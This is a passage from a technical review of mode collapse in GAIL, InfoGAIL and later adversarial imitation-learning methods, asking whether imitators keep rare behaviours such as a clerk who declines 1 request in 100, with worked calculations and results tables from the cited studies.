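A weak discriminator may not detect even that difference. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, apply neural net distance to GAIL and note that in the extreme case, where the discriminators give every state-action pair the same score, the distance is zero whatever the imitator does. In their experiments with simulated robots, a moderate limit on the discriminator's complexity worked better than a strong limit or none. They judged this by task performance, not by which behaviors the imitator kept.

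Some evidence suggests that real GANs produce as little variety as the theorem allows. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, generated batches of images and looked for near-duplicates. If a generator can produce N equally likely images, a batch of about √N is quite likely to contain a duplicate. For one standard GAN trained on faces, batches of about 400 contained a near-duplicate at least half the time, which suggests it could produce fewer than about 160,000 distinct faces. The training set had more than 200,000 images. Variety grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before leveling off, although Arora and Zhang call this a crude first test.

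They also tested a GAN trained on ten equally common classes of images. Duplicates were likely in batches of 50 images for cars and frogs, but birds and ships needed batches of 500. How much of a mode's variety survives therefore doesn't depend only on its share of the data.

Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018) are more optimistic. In *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, they argue that a discriminator only has to be strong against the family of generators in use, not every possible generator. For several families, they design discriminators for which a small neural net distance implies a small Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Successful training then rules out significant mode dropping. They conjecture that real GANs lack variety because of imperfect optimization, which fits the training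 problems described earlier.

Even this guarantee is weaker for rare modes. Dropping a mode that lies a distance d from the rest of the data adds about 0.01d to the Wasserstein distance if the mode holds 1 percent of the data, and 0.5d if it holds half. For one family of generators, Bai and colleagues' guarantee depends on the square of the Wasserstein distance. Ignoring constants, training would have to reach a neural net distance 2,500 times smaller to rule out the loss of the 1 percent mode than to rule out the loss of the larger one.

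## What did GAIL and InfoGAIL do with demonstrations that had several modes?

In theory, GAIL can keep, drop or blend modes, depending on the policy and how training goes. In 2017, several research groups trained it on demonstrations with more than one mode and found both dropping and blending. Most proposed some form of latent code as the remedy, and InfoGAIL is the best-known version.

### How InfoGAIL works

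Suppose drivers pass a slow car on the left in half of their runs and on the right in the other half. Li and colleagues would use a latent code c with two possible values here. The training program draws a value at random before each rollout and keeps it until the rollout ends. The policy becomes π(a|s, c), so it can learn to pass on the left under one value and on the right under the other. Engineers have to choose the number of values and the prior p(c), the probability of drawing each value, in advance. Li and colleagues used a uniform prior, which makes all values equally likely.

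The code does nothing by itself, because a policy that drives the same way under both values loses no reward. InfoGAIL therefore also rewards the policy for behavior that reveals the code. The formal measure is the mutual information between the code and the run τ:

I(c; τ) = H(c) − H(c|τ)

H(c) is the uncertainty about the code before the run, and H(c|τ) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. With two equally likely values, H(c) is log 2, or 0.69. The mutual information is 0.69 if the car passes on a different side under each value, because the side then identifies the code, and zero if the code has no effect on the policy.

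Calculating H(c|τ) requires the true probability of each code given the run, which is hard to obtain. InfoGAIL trains a third network, Q, to estimate it, and uses a lower bound on the mutual information:

L_I(π, Q) = E[log Q(c|τ)] + H(c) ≤ I(c; τ)

If Q always gives the correct code a probability of 0.5, the bound is log 0.5 + 0.69 = 0. If Q always gives it 0.9, the bound is 0.59, so the true mutual information is at least 0.59. To save computation, Q receives single state-action pairs instead of whole runs.

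With D near 1 for the demonstrator, as before, the full objective is:

min over π and Q, max over D: E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] + E_E[log D(s, a)] − λ₁L_I(π, Q) − λ₂H(π)

InfoGAIL uses GAIL's training loop with two additions. After the discriminator's update, Q trains to predict which code produced each of the imitator's state-action pairs. The policy then receives an extra reward for pairs whose code Q predicts correctly.

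Nobody has to label the demonstrations, because Q trains only on the imitator's runs, whose codes the program already knows.

InfoGAIL's mutual-information term does not depend on the demonstrations. A policy that always passed on the right, staying close to the slow car under one code and far from it under the other, would still have a mutual information of 0.69. Only the discriminator gives the policy a reason to use the second code for passing on the left.

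Li and colleagues also replaced the discriminator's loss with one based on the Wasserstein distance. The discriminator, now usually called a critic, gives each pair a score with no upper or lower limit, and training widens the gap between the two average scores:

max over D: E_E[D(s, a)] − E_π[D(s, a)]

The imitator's reward is the critic's score. After each update, the program clips the critic's weights to between −0.01 and 0.01, which limits how sharply the score can change between similar pairs. A critic that easily recognizes every imitation can still score some higher than others, which helps avoid the uninformative rewards described earlier.

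Li and colleagues hoped that the Wasserstein loss would reduce mode collapse, but their test measured only how far a car drove before crashing, and it used policies without a latent code. The average distance was 1,227 with the Wasserstein loss and 1,178 without it, but distance doesn't show whether a policy dropped modes.

### Three circles

The first InfoGAIL experiment used a point moving at constant speed in a plane. The demonstrations contained three circle-like paths without labels. The policy chose the point's next direction from its last five positions and a code with three equally likely values. For a fair comparison, GAIL's policy received the same code but no reward for using it.

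Behavior cloning drifted away from the circles as its errors accumulated. GAIL produced circular paths but did not separate the three modes, and Li and colleagues describe it as trying to learn an average policy. InfoGAIL followed a different circle for each code.

The original evidence for this was a set of plotted paths. In *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models*, Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues (2022) later repeated the experiment, which was InfoGAIL's simplest test, and awarded up to 1 point per step for staying near the right circle. Over 1,000 steps, the demonstrator scored 998 and InfoGAIL scored 766.

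### Two ways to turn and two ways to pass

Li and colleagues then used a car-racing simulator with two tasks. A human driver demonstrated taking a turn on the inside or outside lane in one task, and passing another car on the left or right in the other. There were 80 demonstrations of 100 frames each. The imitator started from a policy trained by behavior cloning and received camera images along with its speed, recent actions and damage. It also earned a small constant reward for every step it stayed on the road without crashing.

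The code had two equally likely values. Early in training, the car often crashed and drove similarly under both. By the end, the plotted paths formed two distinct groups, one for each value, with only a few exceptions.

To test whether the codes matched the human driver's modes, the researchers gave Q state-action pairs from the demonstrations. For turning, it assigned almost all of them to the right mode. The results for passing were:

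| Method | Pairs assigned to the right mode |
|---|---|
| Chance | 50% |
| K-means clustering | 55.4% |
| Principal component analysis | 61.7% |
| InfoGAIL | 81.9% |
| Support vector machine, trained on labels | 85.8% |
| Convolutional network, trained on labels | 90.8% |

InfoGAIL performed nearly as well as methods that were given the correct labels. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because a frame recorded before the driver chooses a side may not show which one it will be.

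But the 81.9 percent measures how well Q sorts the human driver's recordings, not how often the policy passes on each side. The evidence for the policy's behavior is again the plotted paths. If each code reliably makes the car pass on its own side, a uniform prior makes the car use both sides equally often, which is correct only if the human driver did the same. Li and colleagues do not report how many of the 80 runs went each way.

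InfoGAIL also tested a code halfway between the two values in the turning task, and the car took a path between the two lanes. The paper counts this as a sign that the method can generalize to new cases. Under the definition used here, it is blending, which is harmless on an empty bend but would be dangerous when passing a car.

### The car that passed on the right and swung left

In the passing task, GAIL always overtook the other car on the right and then suddenly swung left.

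This result mixed dropping and blending. Passing on the left disappeared, but the car did not simply keep to the right as it did in some of the demonstrations. It combined the start of one mode with the end of the other, rather than averaging the two at the moment of choice.

Li and colleagues attribute the swing to the discriminator, which scores one state-action pair at a time. Suppose each recorded run has 40 frames behind the slow car, 20 alongside it and 40 ahead of it, and drivers pass on each side equally often and then stay on that side. If an imitator always keeps right, its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the drivers, based only on the car's position, is 0.13. If it moves left for the last 20 frames, the divergence falls to 0.04, even though it still never passes on the left. The discriminator can recognize the swing itself as wrong, but the swing lasts only a few frames.

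The policy's design probably contributed too. For each state and code, the policy produced a fixed-width Gaussian, which has only one peak. Without a reward for using the code, GAIL had to pick one side when it reached the other car. The fixed width also made the policy's entropy constant, so the entropy term in the objective could not encourage variety.

InfoGAIL makes the swing from right to left less rewarding, because it gives the policy extra reward for frames that show which code is active. The policy can't earn that reward if the car makes the same swing under both codes. When the car keeps to a different side under each code, the policy earns it on most frames where the car is alongside or ahead of the other car.

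### Copying one demonstration at a time

Wang and colleagues tested GAIL on far more varied demonstrations. They trained 60 policies to control a simulated two-legged walker at target speeds of −1 (backward), 0, 1 and 3 meters per second. The training reward placed few other constraints on movement, so the policies developed peculiar gaits. The researchers recorded 20 ten-second runs from each policy, for a total of 1,200 demonstrations.

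GAIL did not reproduce these gaits coherently. Wang and colleagues report that it "simply meshes different behaviors together" and that its policies were dramatically less diverse than the demonstrations. This suggests that GAIL blended some gaits and dropped others, but their evidence is a video, and they did not count how many of the 60 gaits GAIL reproduced.

Their remedy starts with an encoder, a network that compresses a whole demonstration into a short list of numbers called an embedding (20 numbers for the walker). The encoder is trained together with a cloning policy that reproduces the demonstration's actions from the embedding and the current state. The adversarial stage then works like GAIL, except that the policy tries to imitate one demonstration in each rollout. The policy and the discriminator both receive that demonstration's embedding, and the discriminator learns to distinguish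 the rollout from the demonstration.

The discriminator now compares each walk with one particular demonstration, so a generic walk that resembles other demonstrations no longer earns a high reward. Each demonstration has its own reward function, and training repeatedly uses all of them.

InfoGAIL is weaker in this respect. *Situated GAIL* (2019) points out that InfoGAIL gives the code to the policy but not to the discriminator, so the discriminator cannot reward different behavior for different codes. If the policy passes on the right under a code that should mean "left", the discriminator still classifies its behavior as human driving.

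Wang and colleagues tested their method by comparing the walker's average speed with the speed in the demonstration it was copying. Across 660 demonstrations, 11 from each of the 60 policies, the adversarial stage brought the two speeds closer than cloning alone did. They did not include GAIL in this comparison. Two gaits can have the same speed, so this measure could miss the loss of a style.

The method also worked on a simulated humanoid with 250 demonstrations from six controllers. Cloning alone copied the movements fairly well, but adding adversarial training made the humanoid fall less often. The embedding kept its behavior varied.

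### When only one skill survives

*Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues, 2017) contains the clearest examples of dropping. It presents nearly the same method as InfoGAIL, developed at the same time. Hausman and colleagues started from a different goal, a policy that varies a lot overall but behaves predictably once it has a code, and derived the same extra reward for making the code easy to predict.

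They trained simulated robots on mixed demonstrations of several tasks, shuffling the state-action pairs so that nothing showed which pairs belonged to the same run. The GAIL baseline had a code but no reward for using it:

| Demonstrations | GAIL kept | With the extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Arm reaching 2 targets | 1 target | Both targets |
| Arm reaching 4 targets | 2 targets | All 4 targets |
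| Walker running forward, running backward or jumping | Jumping | All three skills |
| Humanoid running forward, running backward or balancing | Balancing | All three, but running backward less well |

The researchers scored the walker and humanoid on every skill under every code, so the results show directly which skills survived. GAIL's humanoid balanced under all of its codes and never learned to run. The mode with the least movement survived here, so adversarial training does not always favor the most active behavior. Balancing was a separate task, though, so standing still was not a cautious behavior in this case.

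In the results above, the number of code values equaled the number of modes. Hausman and colleagues also tried a continuous code, which can take any value between −1 and 1, so that engineers would not need to know the number of modes. With this code, the policy found both targets when there were two, but only two of the four when there were four, so the extra reward alone was not enough to recover every mode.

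Another of their experiments shows that the extra reward can create differences that are not in the demonstrations. All the demonstrations reached a single target in one consistent way, but the code had two values, and after training the arm took a different path to the target under each. (The researchers used only a subset of the recorded pairs to make this easier.) A policy with two recognizable behaviors might therefore have learned two versions of one mode and still be missing another.

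This limits one of the warning signs they recommend. If the network that predicts the code has a high or rising loss, the policy has probably collapsed onto one behavior. A low loss shows that the codes produce different behaviors, but those behaviors may not cover everything in the demonstrations.

### Driving styles and labeled maneuvers

A driver may be aggressive or patient for a whole journey, whereas passing a car takes seconds. Kuefler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning*, adapted InfoGAIL to imitate these longer-lasting styles. Their method, Burn-InfoGAIL, infers the code from a short recording of a particular driver, then takes over the car and drives in the same style. Ordinary InfoGAIL picks a code at random, so it might take over from a slow driver and drive fast.

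They used simulated drivers with four styles:

- Aggressive drivers were fast and left small gaps.
- Speeders were fast and left large gaps.
- Tailgaters were slow and left small gaps.
- Passive drivers were slow and left large gaps.

The training set had 960 five-second demonstrations. Adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for random groupings and 1 for perfect agreement, measured how well the inferred codes matched the real styles. Burn-InfoGAIL scored 0.38 and InfoGAIL 0.16, while a classifier trained on the correct labels scored 0.95, so both methods missed much of the difference between styles.

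GAIL copied differences in style for about ten seconds and then drifted toward an average policy. GAIL and InfoGAIL also drove backward in 17.7 and 12.6 percent of time steps, respectively. None of the four styles involved reversing, so this was probably invented behavior. (The simulation kept running after a car reversed or crashed, which may have raised these figures.)

Burn-InfoGAIL can itself collapse because it infers the codes that it later has to predict. Without a safeguard, it assigned every driver the same code, which made its predictions perfectly accurate but uninformative. Kuefler and Kochenderfer prevented this by rewarding equal use of all four codes, assuming that the four driving styles are equally common.

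*Triple-GAIL* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used real highway recordings and labeled each run as a left lane change, a right lane change or lane keeping. It added a selector, a network that chooses the maneuver based on the current traffic. The discriminator also receives the label, so it can penalize a left lane change when the label is lane keeping.

They measured the mismatch separately for each maneuver, using the KL divergence between the imitator's positions on the road and the human drivers':

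| Method | Change left | Keep lane | Change right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 3,827 | 4,008 | 2,581 |
| GAIL | 1,764 | 1,893 | 606 |
| GAIL with labels and a separately trained selector | 1,297 | 1,892 | 977 |
| Triple-GAIL | 447 | 685 | 392 |

Labels did not always help, and with a separately trained selector they made right lane changes worse than in plain GAIL. Triple-GAIL trains the selector and policy together and did better on all three maneuvers. Its selector chose the correct maneuver 90.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.2 percent for the separately trained one. Fei and colleagues did not test InfoGAIL, and their figures do not measure how often each imitator changed lanes.

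### A rerun with up to six modes

The study by Vahabpour and colleagues appears to be the closest thing to a replication of the 2017 results. They tested InfoGAIL and the method of Wang and colleagues on the three circles and on simulated robots that had to move in several directions or at several speeds.

Their own method finds the codes without an encoder or a network like Q. For each demonstration, it tries several codes and keeps the one with which the policy best predicts the recorded actions. It then trains the policy to predict those actions better with that code. This resembles clustering, because similar demonstrations end up with similar codes. They tested the method both as pure behavior cloning and combined with GAIL.

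They matched each code to the mode that gave the best total and then scored how well the policy performed that mode:

| Task | Modes | Demonstrator | InfoGAIL | Wang and colleagues' method | New method, cloning | New method with GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 3 | 998 | 766 | 912 | 992 | 986 |
| Four-legged robot, directions | 2 | 1,069 | 221 | −385 | 1,165 | 1,101 |
| Four-legged robot, directions | 6 | 1,032 | −15 | −573 | 1,073 | 1,023 |
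| Cheetah robot, directions | 2 | 1,686 | 484 | 84 | 222 | 1,533 |
| Humanoid, directions | 6 | 6,207 | 1,334 | 2,286 | 5,996 | 5,458 |
| Walker, speeds | 6 | 1,965 | 947 | 1,184 | 1,915 | 1,699 |
| Hopper, speeds | 6 | 2,230 | 1,217 | 1,066 | 2,222 | 2,015 |

These results are a serious challenge to the older methods, but a low score could reflect either lost modes or clumsy movement. A robot that tries all six directions but keeps falling over still scores badly. The researchers also had an interest in their own method doing well. They tried a range of weights for InfoGAIL's mutual-information term, which makes the comparison fairer, but they gave InfoGAIL random codes during its initial cloning stage, which may have taught the policy to ignore the codes.

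Another test came closer to measuring coverage. A robot arm had to reach targets spread evenly through a cube, and the researchers estimated the entropy of the places it reached. The demonstrator's entropy was 2.18 nats, compared with 2.05 for the new cloning method, 0.85 for Wang and colleagues' method and 0.27 for InfoGAIL. InfoGAIL's shortfall of 1.91 nats is equivalent to reaching places spread evenly over only about 15 percent of the demonstrator's volume (e^−1.91 ≈ 0.15).

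On six of the seven tasks in the table, cloning alone scored higher than cloning combined with GAIL. Cloning seems to have preserved the modes, which fits the earlier argument that a cloning update uses the demonstrator's examples even when the imitator never produces them. Adding GAIL made the policy more robust. When the researchers switched the code mid-run, the four-legged robot often fell over with cloning alone but changed direction successfully with GAIL added.

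### Mostly equal modes, and none of them cautious

In most of these experiments, the modes were about equally common, or the method assumed they were. Wang and colleagues recorded 20 runs from every policy. Fei and colleagues chose 50 runs of each maneuver, although highway drivers keep their lane far more often than they change it. If GAIL loses half of the arm's targets under these favorable conditions, it is probably at least as likely to lose a mode that makes up only 1 percent of the demonstrations.

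InfoGAIL also usually gave its latent code one value per mode, which required knowing the number of modes in advance. Someone with recordings of real people may not know this number, especially if one mode is an occasional refusal that nobody has noticed.

No mode in these experiments consisted of hesitating, deferring or declining. The passive driving style comes closest, but those drivers were slow and kept their distance all the time, rather than only in certain states. Applying any of these results to the clerk who declines 1 request in 100 is therefore an inference.

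### Newer work on robot movement

In 2025 and 2026, researchers have mostly tried to prevent mode collapse rather than measure it again. Much of their work uses adversarial motion priors (AMP), a method derived from GAIL in which the discriminator scores short pieces of movement without needing the demonstrator's actions. *Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors* (2025) reports that AMP tends to collapse when the recordings contain several behaviors. It addresses this by giving the discriminator an embedding of the skill, which is close to what Wang and colleagues did in 2017.

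Other engineers train a separate discriminator for each skill. *SkillX* (2026), which teaches a humanoid robot to play soccer, argues that a shared discriminator gives ambiguous rewards and blurs the differences between skills. *Push the Limit* (2026) uses four discriminators for a humanoid that sprints and takes sharp corners. Only the discriminator for the current skill provides the reward, so the robot cannot earn it by performing a different skill. Separate discriminators require engineers to identify each skill in advance, so a brief pause that nobody has labeled would not get one.

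InfoGAIL's central idea is still in use. Li, Hutter and Krause describe several motion-imitation methods that maximize the mutual information between a code and the resulting movement. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) uses a similar reward outside adversarial imitation to stop reinforcement learning from erasing modes that a policy already has.

Adversarial training does not always cause collapse. *MaskAdapt* (2026) measured how broadly simulated characters covered the phases of their reference movements, on a scale from 0 (collapse) to 1 (broad coverage). Ordinary AMP scored 0.91 when it received the character's full state. But a character can score high on this kind of measure even if it has lost something rare. If the score is the entropy of the visited frames divided by its maximum, a character that visits 990 of 1,000 frames equally often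 and never visits the other ten would score 0.999.

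## Do latent codes keep behaviors that are rare?

InfoGAIL samples each value of its latent code equally often. This works for modeling a driver who passes on the left in half of all runs, but not a clerk who declines 1 request in 100.

### Two codes and a 99-to-1 split

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the clerk never pauses. The clerk proceeds quickly with 50 percent of requests, proceeds slowly with 49 percent and declines 1 percent. Each request is a separate rollout, and the imitator has two equally likely codes. It could use them in several ways:

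| What the codes do | Requests declined | JS divergence | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proceeds and the other declines | 50% | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| One proceeds quickly and the other slowly | 0% | 0.0035 | 0.69 |
| One proceeds quickly, and the other proceeds slowly but declines 2% of the time | 1% | 0 | 0.69 |

In the first row, the midpoint between the clerk and the imitator proceeds with 74.5 percent of requests and declines 25.5 percent. The two halves of the JS divergence are then:

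- KL(P‖M) = 0.99 × log(0.99/0.745) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.255) = 0.249
- KL(Q‖M) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.745) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.255) = 0.137

Half their sum is 0.19. This ignores the difference between quick and slow work, which the imitator can copy under its first code. Using a separate code for declining is therefore penalized about 55 times as heavily as dropping it. InfoGAIL's mutual-information term is 0.69 in every row, so it can't correct this, even with more weight.

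The policy in the third row matches the clerk perfectly, so a policy can keep a rare behavior under a uniform prior. But the code does nothing to preserve declining here, because the policy has to decline at random 2 percent of the time under its second code, and it can stop doing so just as a GAIL policy can.

With two equally likely codes, a behavior has to make up about 17 percent of the demonstrations before giving it a code results in a lower loss than dropping it. Adding codes lowers this threshold because each code then covers a smaller share of rollouts. If declining makes up 1 percent of the demonstrations, the imitator would need about 30 codes before giving one to declining resulted in a lower loss than never declining, and the other 29 would all have to go to variants of proceeding.

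Fu, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe a case similar to the second row in *Learning Diverse Natural Behaviors for Enhancing the Agility of Quadrupedal Robots*. They trained a four-legged robot on recordings of real dogs that walked, paced, trotted, cantered and jumped in very unequal amounts. They report that InfoGAIL tended to learn the wrong categories, for example by treating a fast trot and a slow trot as separate behaviors. If there are only as many codes as behaviors, splitting one behavior in two leaves another without a code.

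### Unequal codes

One remedy is to draw the codes at unequal rates, say one code 99 percent of the time and the other 1 percent. The imitator can then match the clerk exactly by declining under the rare code. But it could also use the rare code for an unusual way of proceeding, which again carries a penalty of only about 0.0035 and gives the same mutual information. Drawing the codes at the right rates removes the penalty for keeping the behavior, but the incentive to keep it is still tiny.

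In *Elastic-InfoGAN*, Ojha, Singh and colleagues (2019) tested codes with unequal probabilities on InfoGAN, the image-generation method that InfoGAIL adapts. They started from the observation that InfoGAN separates handwritten digits well when all ten are equally common, but mixes them up or repeats them when some are rarer than others.

Engineers rarely know the true frequencies, so Elastic-InfoGAN learns them. This is difficult because drawing a code is an abrupt choice, and gradient training needs to know how a small change in a code's probability would change the output. The researchers therefore use a smooth substitute called the Gumbel-Softmax distribution:

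c_i = exp((log p_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + g_j)/τ)

Here p_i is the probability of code i, and g_i is a random number from a fixed distribution. The program adds g_i to log p_i for each code and gives most of the weight to the code with the highest total, which is code i with probability p_i. When the temperature τ is low, the code with the highest total gets nearly all the weight, so the result is almost an ordinary draw but still varies smoothly with p_i.

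Elastic-InfoGAN also adds a contrastive loss when training Q, the network that predicts the code. This loss trains Q to give similar internal features to two versions of the same image, such as a car and its mirror image, and different features to different images. This discourages Q from sorting cars by the direction they face.

The researchers measured success by normalized mutual information (NMI), which is 0 when the codes have no relation to the real classes and 1 when they match perfectly:

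| Images | Equal codes | True frequencies | Learned frequencies | Learned frequencies and contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.836 | 0.889 |
| Faces | 0.666 | 0.694 | 0.760 | 0.792 |
| 3D cars | 0.499 | 0.451 | 0.400 | 0.850 |
| 3D chairs | 0.253 | 0.174 | 0.236 | 0.650 |
| Mixed 3D objects | 0.638 | 0.549 | 0.603 | 0.790 |

Giving InfoGAN the true frequencies helped a little on two datasets and hurt on three. Ojha and colleagues suggest that near-identical images add little variety, so a class's useful share of the data may differ from its share of the images. But on the 3D objects, the contrastive loss made a larger difference than any change to the frequencies. The main problem there was apparently codes that captured the wrong feature, such as the direction a car faced.

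These imbalances were also mild. The digits' shares ranged from about 2 to 21 percent, and the most common face had 13 times as many images as the rarest. The researchers acknowledge that their method may not suit highly skewed data. They also found that learned probabilities that started out very unequal were hard to correct during training, so they set them equal at the start. A rare behavior's code may therefore not recover if its probability falls too low during training.

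### How Ess-InfoGAIL works

*Ess-InfoGAIL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) brought learned code probabilities to adversarial imitation and added a small number of labels. It illustrates imbalance with human movement, where walking is common and jumping is rare. It makes three main changes to InfoGAIL.

**Labels.** Someone labels a small part of the demonstrations, between 0.5 and 2 percent in most experiments, with the mode each one shows. The network Q then has two jobs. It predicts the label of each labeled demonstration and the code behind each of the imitator's state-action pairs. Because the same network does both, code 2 comes to mean whatever label 2 means. (A second, continuous code captures variations in style within a mode.)

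This breaks the tie in the clerk example. If code 2 means "decline", a policy that proceeds slowly under code 2 loses reward because Q classifies the behavior as proceeding.

Training adjusts the probability of each code, p(c), with the same Gumbel-Softmax formula. The discriminator pushes the imitator to match how often the demonstrator jumps, because an imitator that jumps too often is easier to tell apart from the demonstrator.

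A dedicated code also keeps the policy trying the rare behavior and receiving feedback on it. If the program draws a "decline" code for 1 percent of rollouts, a batch of 1,000 contains about ten attempts to decline. This lasts only as long as the learned probability stays near 1 percent.

**A regularizer.** The third change makes use of the unlabeled demonstrations through a term that training maximizes:

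L_RIM = −(average entropy of Q's predictions) − KL(Q(y)‖p(c)) − R

The first part rewards Q for sorting each unlabeled pair confidently into one mode. The second compares Q(y), the share of demonstrations that Q assigns to each mode, with the learned code probabilities. R discourages needlessly complex networks.

Linking the regularizer to the learned probabilities p(c) keeps it from penalizing a correct but imbalanced answer. Suppose Q correctly sorts 99 percent of the clerk's records as proceeding and 1 percent as declining. The penalty would be 0.64 if the regularizer assumed equally common modes, but it is zero with p(c) at 99 and 1 percent. With the same p(c), however, wrongly sorting every record as proceeding would add a penalty of only log(1/0.99), or 0.01. The regularizer therefore does little to make Q find the rare records, which depends mostly on the labels.

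One part of the objective could even push the codes back toward equal probabilities. The bound on mutual information includes H(c), which falls from 0.69 to 0.056 if two equally likely codes change to a 99-to-1 split. Moving to the clerk's true rates therefore worsens this term by 0.64, while improving the adversarial part of the objective by only 0.39 (twice the JS divergence). If the two parts had equal weight and the probability updates included H(c), equal probabilities would score better than the true rates. Fu and colleagues train the mutual information term with an ordinary classification loss, which may leave H(c) out.

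### The six targets

The most informative experiment used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The demonstrations showed the arm reaching six targets, and its observations did not indicate which target to choose. In the main test, two targets each made up about 45 percent of the demonstrations, two made up 4.5 percent each, and two made up 0.45 percent each.

Fu and colleagues compared seven methods:

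| Method | Labels | Code probabilities | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | None | No learned link to behavior | 0.153 |
| InfoGAIL | None | Equal | 0.301 |
| Elastic-InfoGAIL | None | Learned | 0.311 |
| ACGAIL | All demonstrations | Not learned | 0.537 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL without the regularizer | 0.5% | Learned | 0.575 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL without learned probabilities | 0.5% | Not learned | 0.607 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | 0.5% | Learned | 0.662 |

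Elastic-InfoGAIL is their adaptation of Elastic-InfoGAN, and ACGAIL is an earlier method that uses an auxiliary classifier and a label for every demonstration.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the labels. Without them, learned probabilities and a contrastive loss raised the score only from 0.301 to 0.311. With labels, the score was 0.607 without learned probabilities, and learning the probabilities added 0.055. The contrastive loss may have helped little because movement data have no obvious equivalent of a mirror image, so the researchers used random noise instead.

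ACGAIL scored lower than Ess-InfoGAIL despite having far more labels. The researchers suggest that the imbalance in those labels impaired ACGAIL's classifier, while Ess-InfoGAIL used the same amount of labeled data for every mode. A few balanced labels may therefore be more useful for a rare mode than many unbalanced ones.

### What the score misses

NMI measures how well the codes match the targets that the arm reaches. It doesn't measure whether the arm reaches each target at the right rate, and it can be high even if some targets have disappeared. On the usual definition, it is the mutual information between codes and targets divided by the average of their entropies. For six equally common codes that always produce the same target, it works out as follows:

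| Targets the arm reaches | NMI |
|---|---|
| All six, one per code | 1.00 |
| Four, with two codes repeating the common targets | 0.85 |
| Only the two common targets, with three codes each | 0.56 |

An arm that never reached the two rarest targets could therefore score higher than Ess-InfoGAIL's 0.662. One that reached every target equally often would score a perfect 1, despite reaching the rarest ones about 37 times too often. InfoGAIL's 0.301 is below even the bottom row, so its codes can't have selected reliably among the common targets either.

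A second measure, average entropy, is lower when each code produces one target and each target has one code. InfoGAIL scored 1.113, slightly worse than GAIL's 1.055, while Ess-InfoGAIL scored 0.587.

The task reward is better evidence that Ess-InfoGAIL kept the rare targets, because the researchers calculated it separately for each mode and then averaged, so a rare target counted as much as a common one. On a normalized scale, Ess-InfoGAIL scored 0.93 and InfoGAIL 0.22. If missing a target scores about zero, an arm that missed two of the six could score at most about 0.67, so Ess-InfoGAIL's policy could probably reach all of them.

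But the reward doesn't measure how often the policy would reach each target when the program draws the codes itself. That depends on the learned probabilities, which the researchers do not compare with the true frequencies. An imitator of the clerk could therefore decline when given the right code but still not decline 1 request in 100 when the program draws the codes.

### Was imbalance the cause?

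Fu and colleagues increased the imbalance from 20-fold to 200-fold. InfoGAIL's NMI fell from 0.328 to 0.291, and Ess-InfoGAIL's fell from 0.704 to 0.625. Ess-InfoGAIL still did much better at 200-fold than InfoGAIL did at 20-fold.

These results do not show that imbalance caused InfoGAIL's failure. Its score was already poor at 20-fold, and its decline of 0.037 was smaller than the standard deviation between training runs at 200-fold. The comparison has no run with equally common targets, which could have shown how much of the problem existed without imbalance. There is reason to suspect that much of it did, because in the experiments by Hausman and colleagues, an arm trained with GAIL reached only two of four targets, although none was rare. InfoGAIL also did poorly with fewer modes, scoring only 0.329 with two targets.

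The design also limits how much the score could change. Only the two rarest targets became rarer, each falling from about 2.2 to 0.23 percent of the demonstrations, while the other four kept nearly the same shares. Poor performance on the common targets could hide a large change on the rare ones. Counting how often each policy reached each target would have shown more directly whether it kept the rare behaviors.

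The labels also made the rare targets less rare than they appear. The researchers generated demonstrations for each target separately, set aside an equal amount from each to label, and mixed the rest in unequal proportions. They report that labeling 0.1 percent of the data meant two runs per target, so the standard 0.5 percent would be about ten. At 200-fold imbalance, the unlabeled data contained only about two runs of each rare target. Ess-InfoGAIL may therefore have received more labeled examples of these targets than unlabeled ones. Someone who starts with a real, unbalanced dataset cannot label ten examples of a behavior that appears in it only twice.

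### BAGAIL and later methods

Gu and Zhu (2024) address the same problem in *BAGAIL*. They write that most methods for imitating several modes need roughly equal amounts of data for each mode, and otherwise tend to collapse or learn only the most common one. Their example modes are driving on the left, keeping to the lane and driving on the right.

Conditional behavior cloning first trains the policy to copy the demonstrator's actions for a given mode. Adversarial training then uses a discriminator whose output is modified to balance classifying behavior as real or not with classifying its mode. The policy earns a reward only if its behavior looks real and belongs to the correct mode.

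Both stages address weaknesses of InfoGAIL. Unlike InfoGAIL's discriminator, BAGAIL's does not reward an imitation clerk for proceeding slowly under the "decline" code. Because cloning comes first, the policy can already decline when adversarial training begins and doesn't have to discover declining by chance. Gu and Zhu report that their method came close to the expert on each mode and was more stable than other methods. However, rewarding the correct mode requires a way to tell which mode each demonstration shows.

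The 2025 robot-dog controller extends Ess-InfoGAIL to a real robot. Fu, Dong and colleagues preset five modes, labeled less than 5 percent of the recordings and adjusted the code probabilities during training. They also duplicated labeled recordings to reduce the differences between modes, so they did not rely on learned probabilities alone. Their tests again used NMI and average entropy, and on these measures the method matched codes to behaviors better than GAIL, InfoGAIL and ACGAIL did. Neither measure shows whether the robot jumps as often as a real dog.

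Other recent work has moved away from latent codes. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) addresses imbalanced data in behavior cloning. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites Ess-InfoGAIL and BAGAIL as studies of imbalanced demonstrations but proposes rewarding exploration instead. Its imitator earns a bonus for unfamiliar state-action pairs and for some departures from the demonstrations. This bonus might lead a policy to retry an action it had abandoned. But the goal is to outperform the demonstrator on games and simulated robot tasks, and a higher score is not evidence that the imitator kept the demonstrator's rare behavior.

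### A behavior nobody labeled

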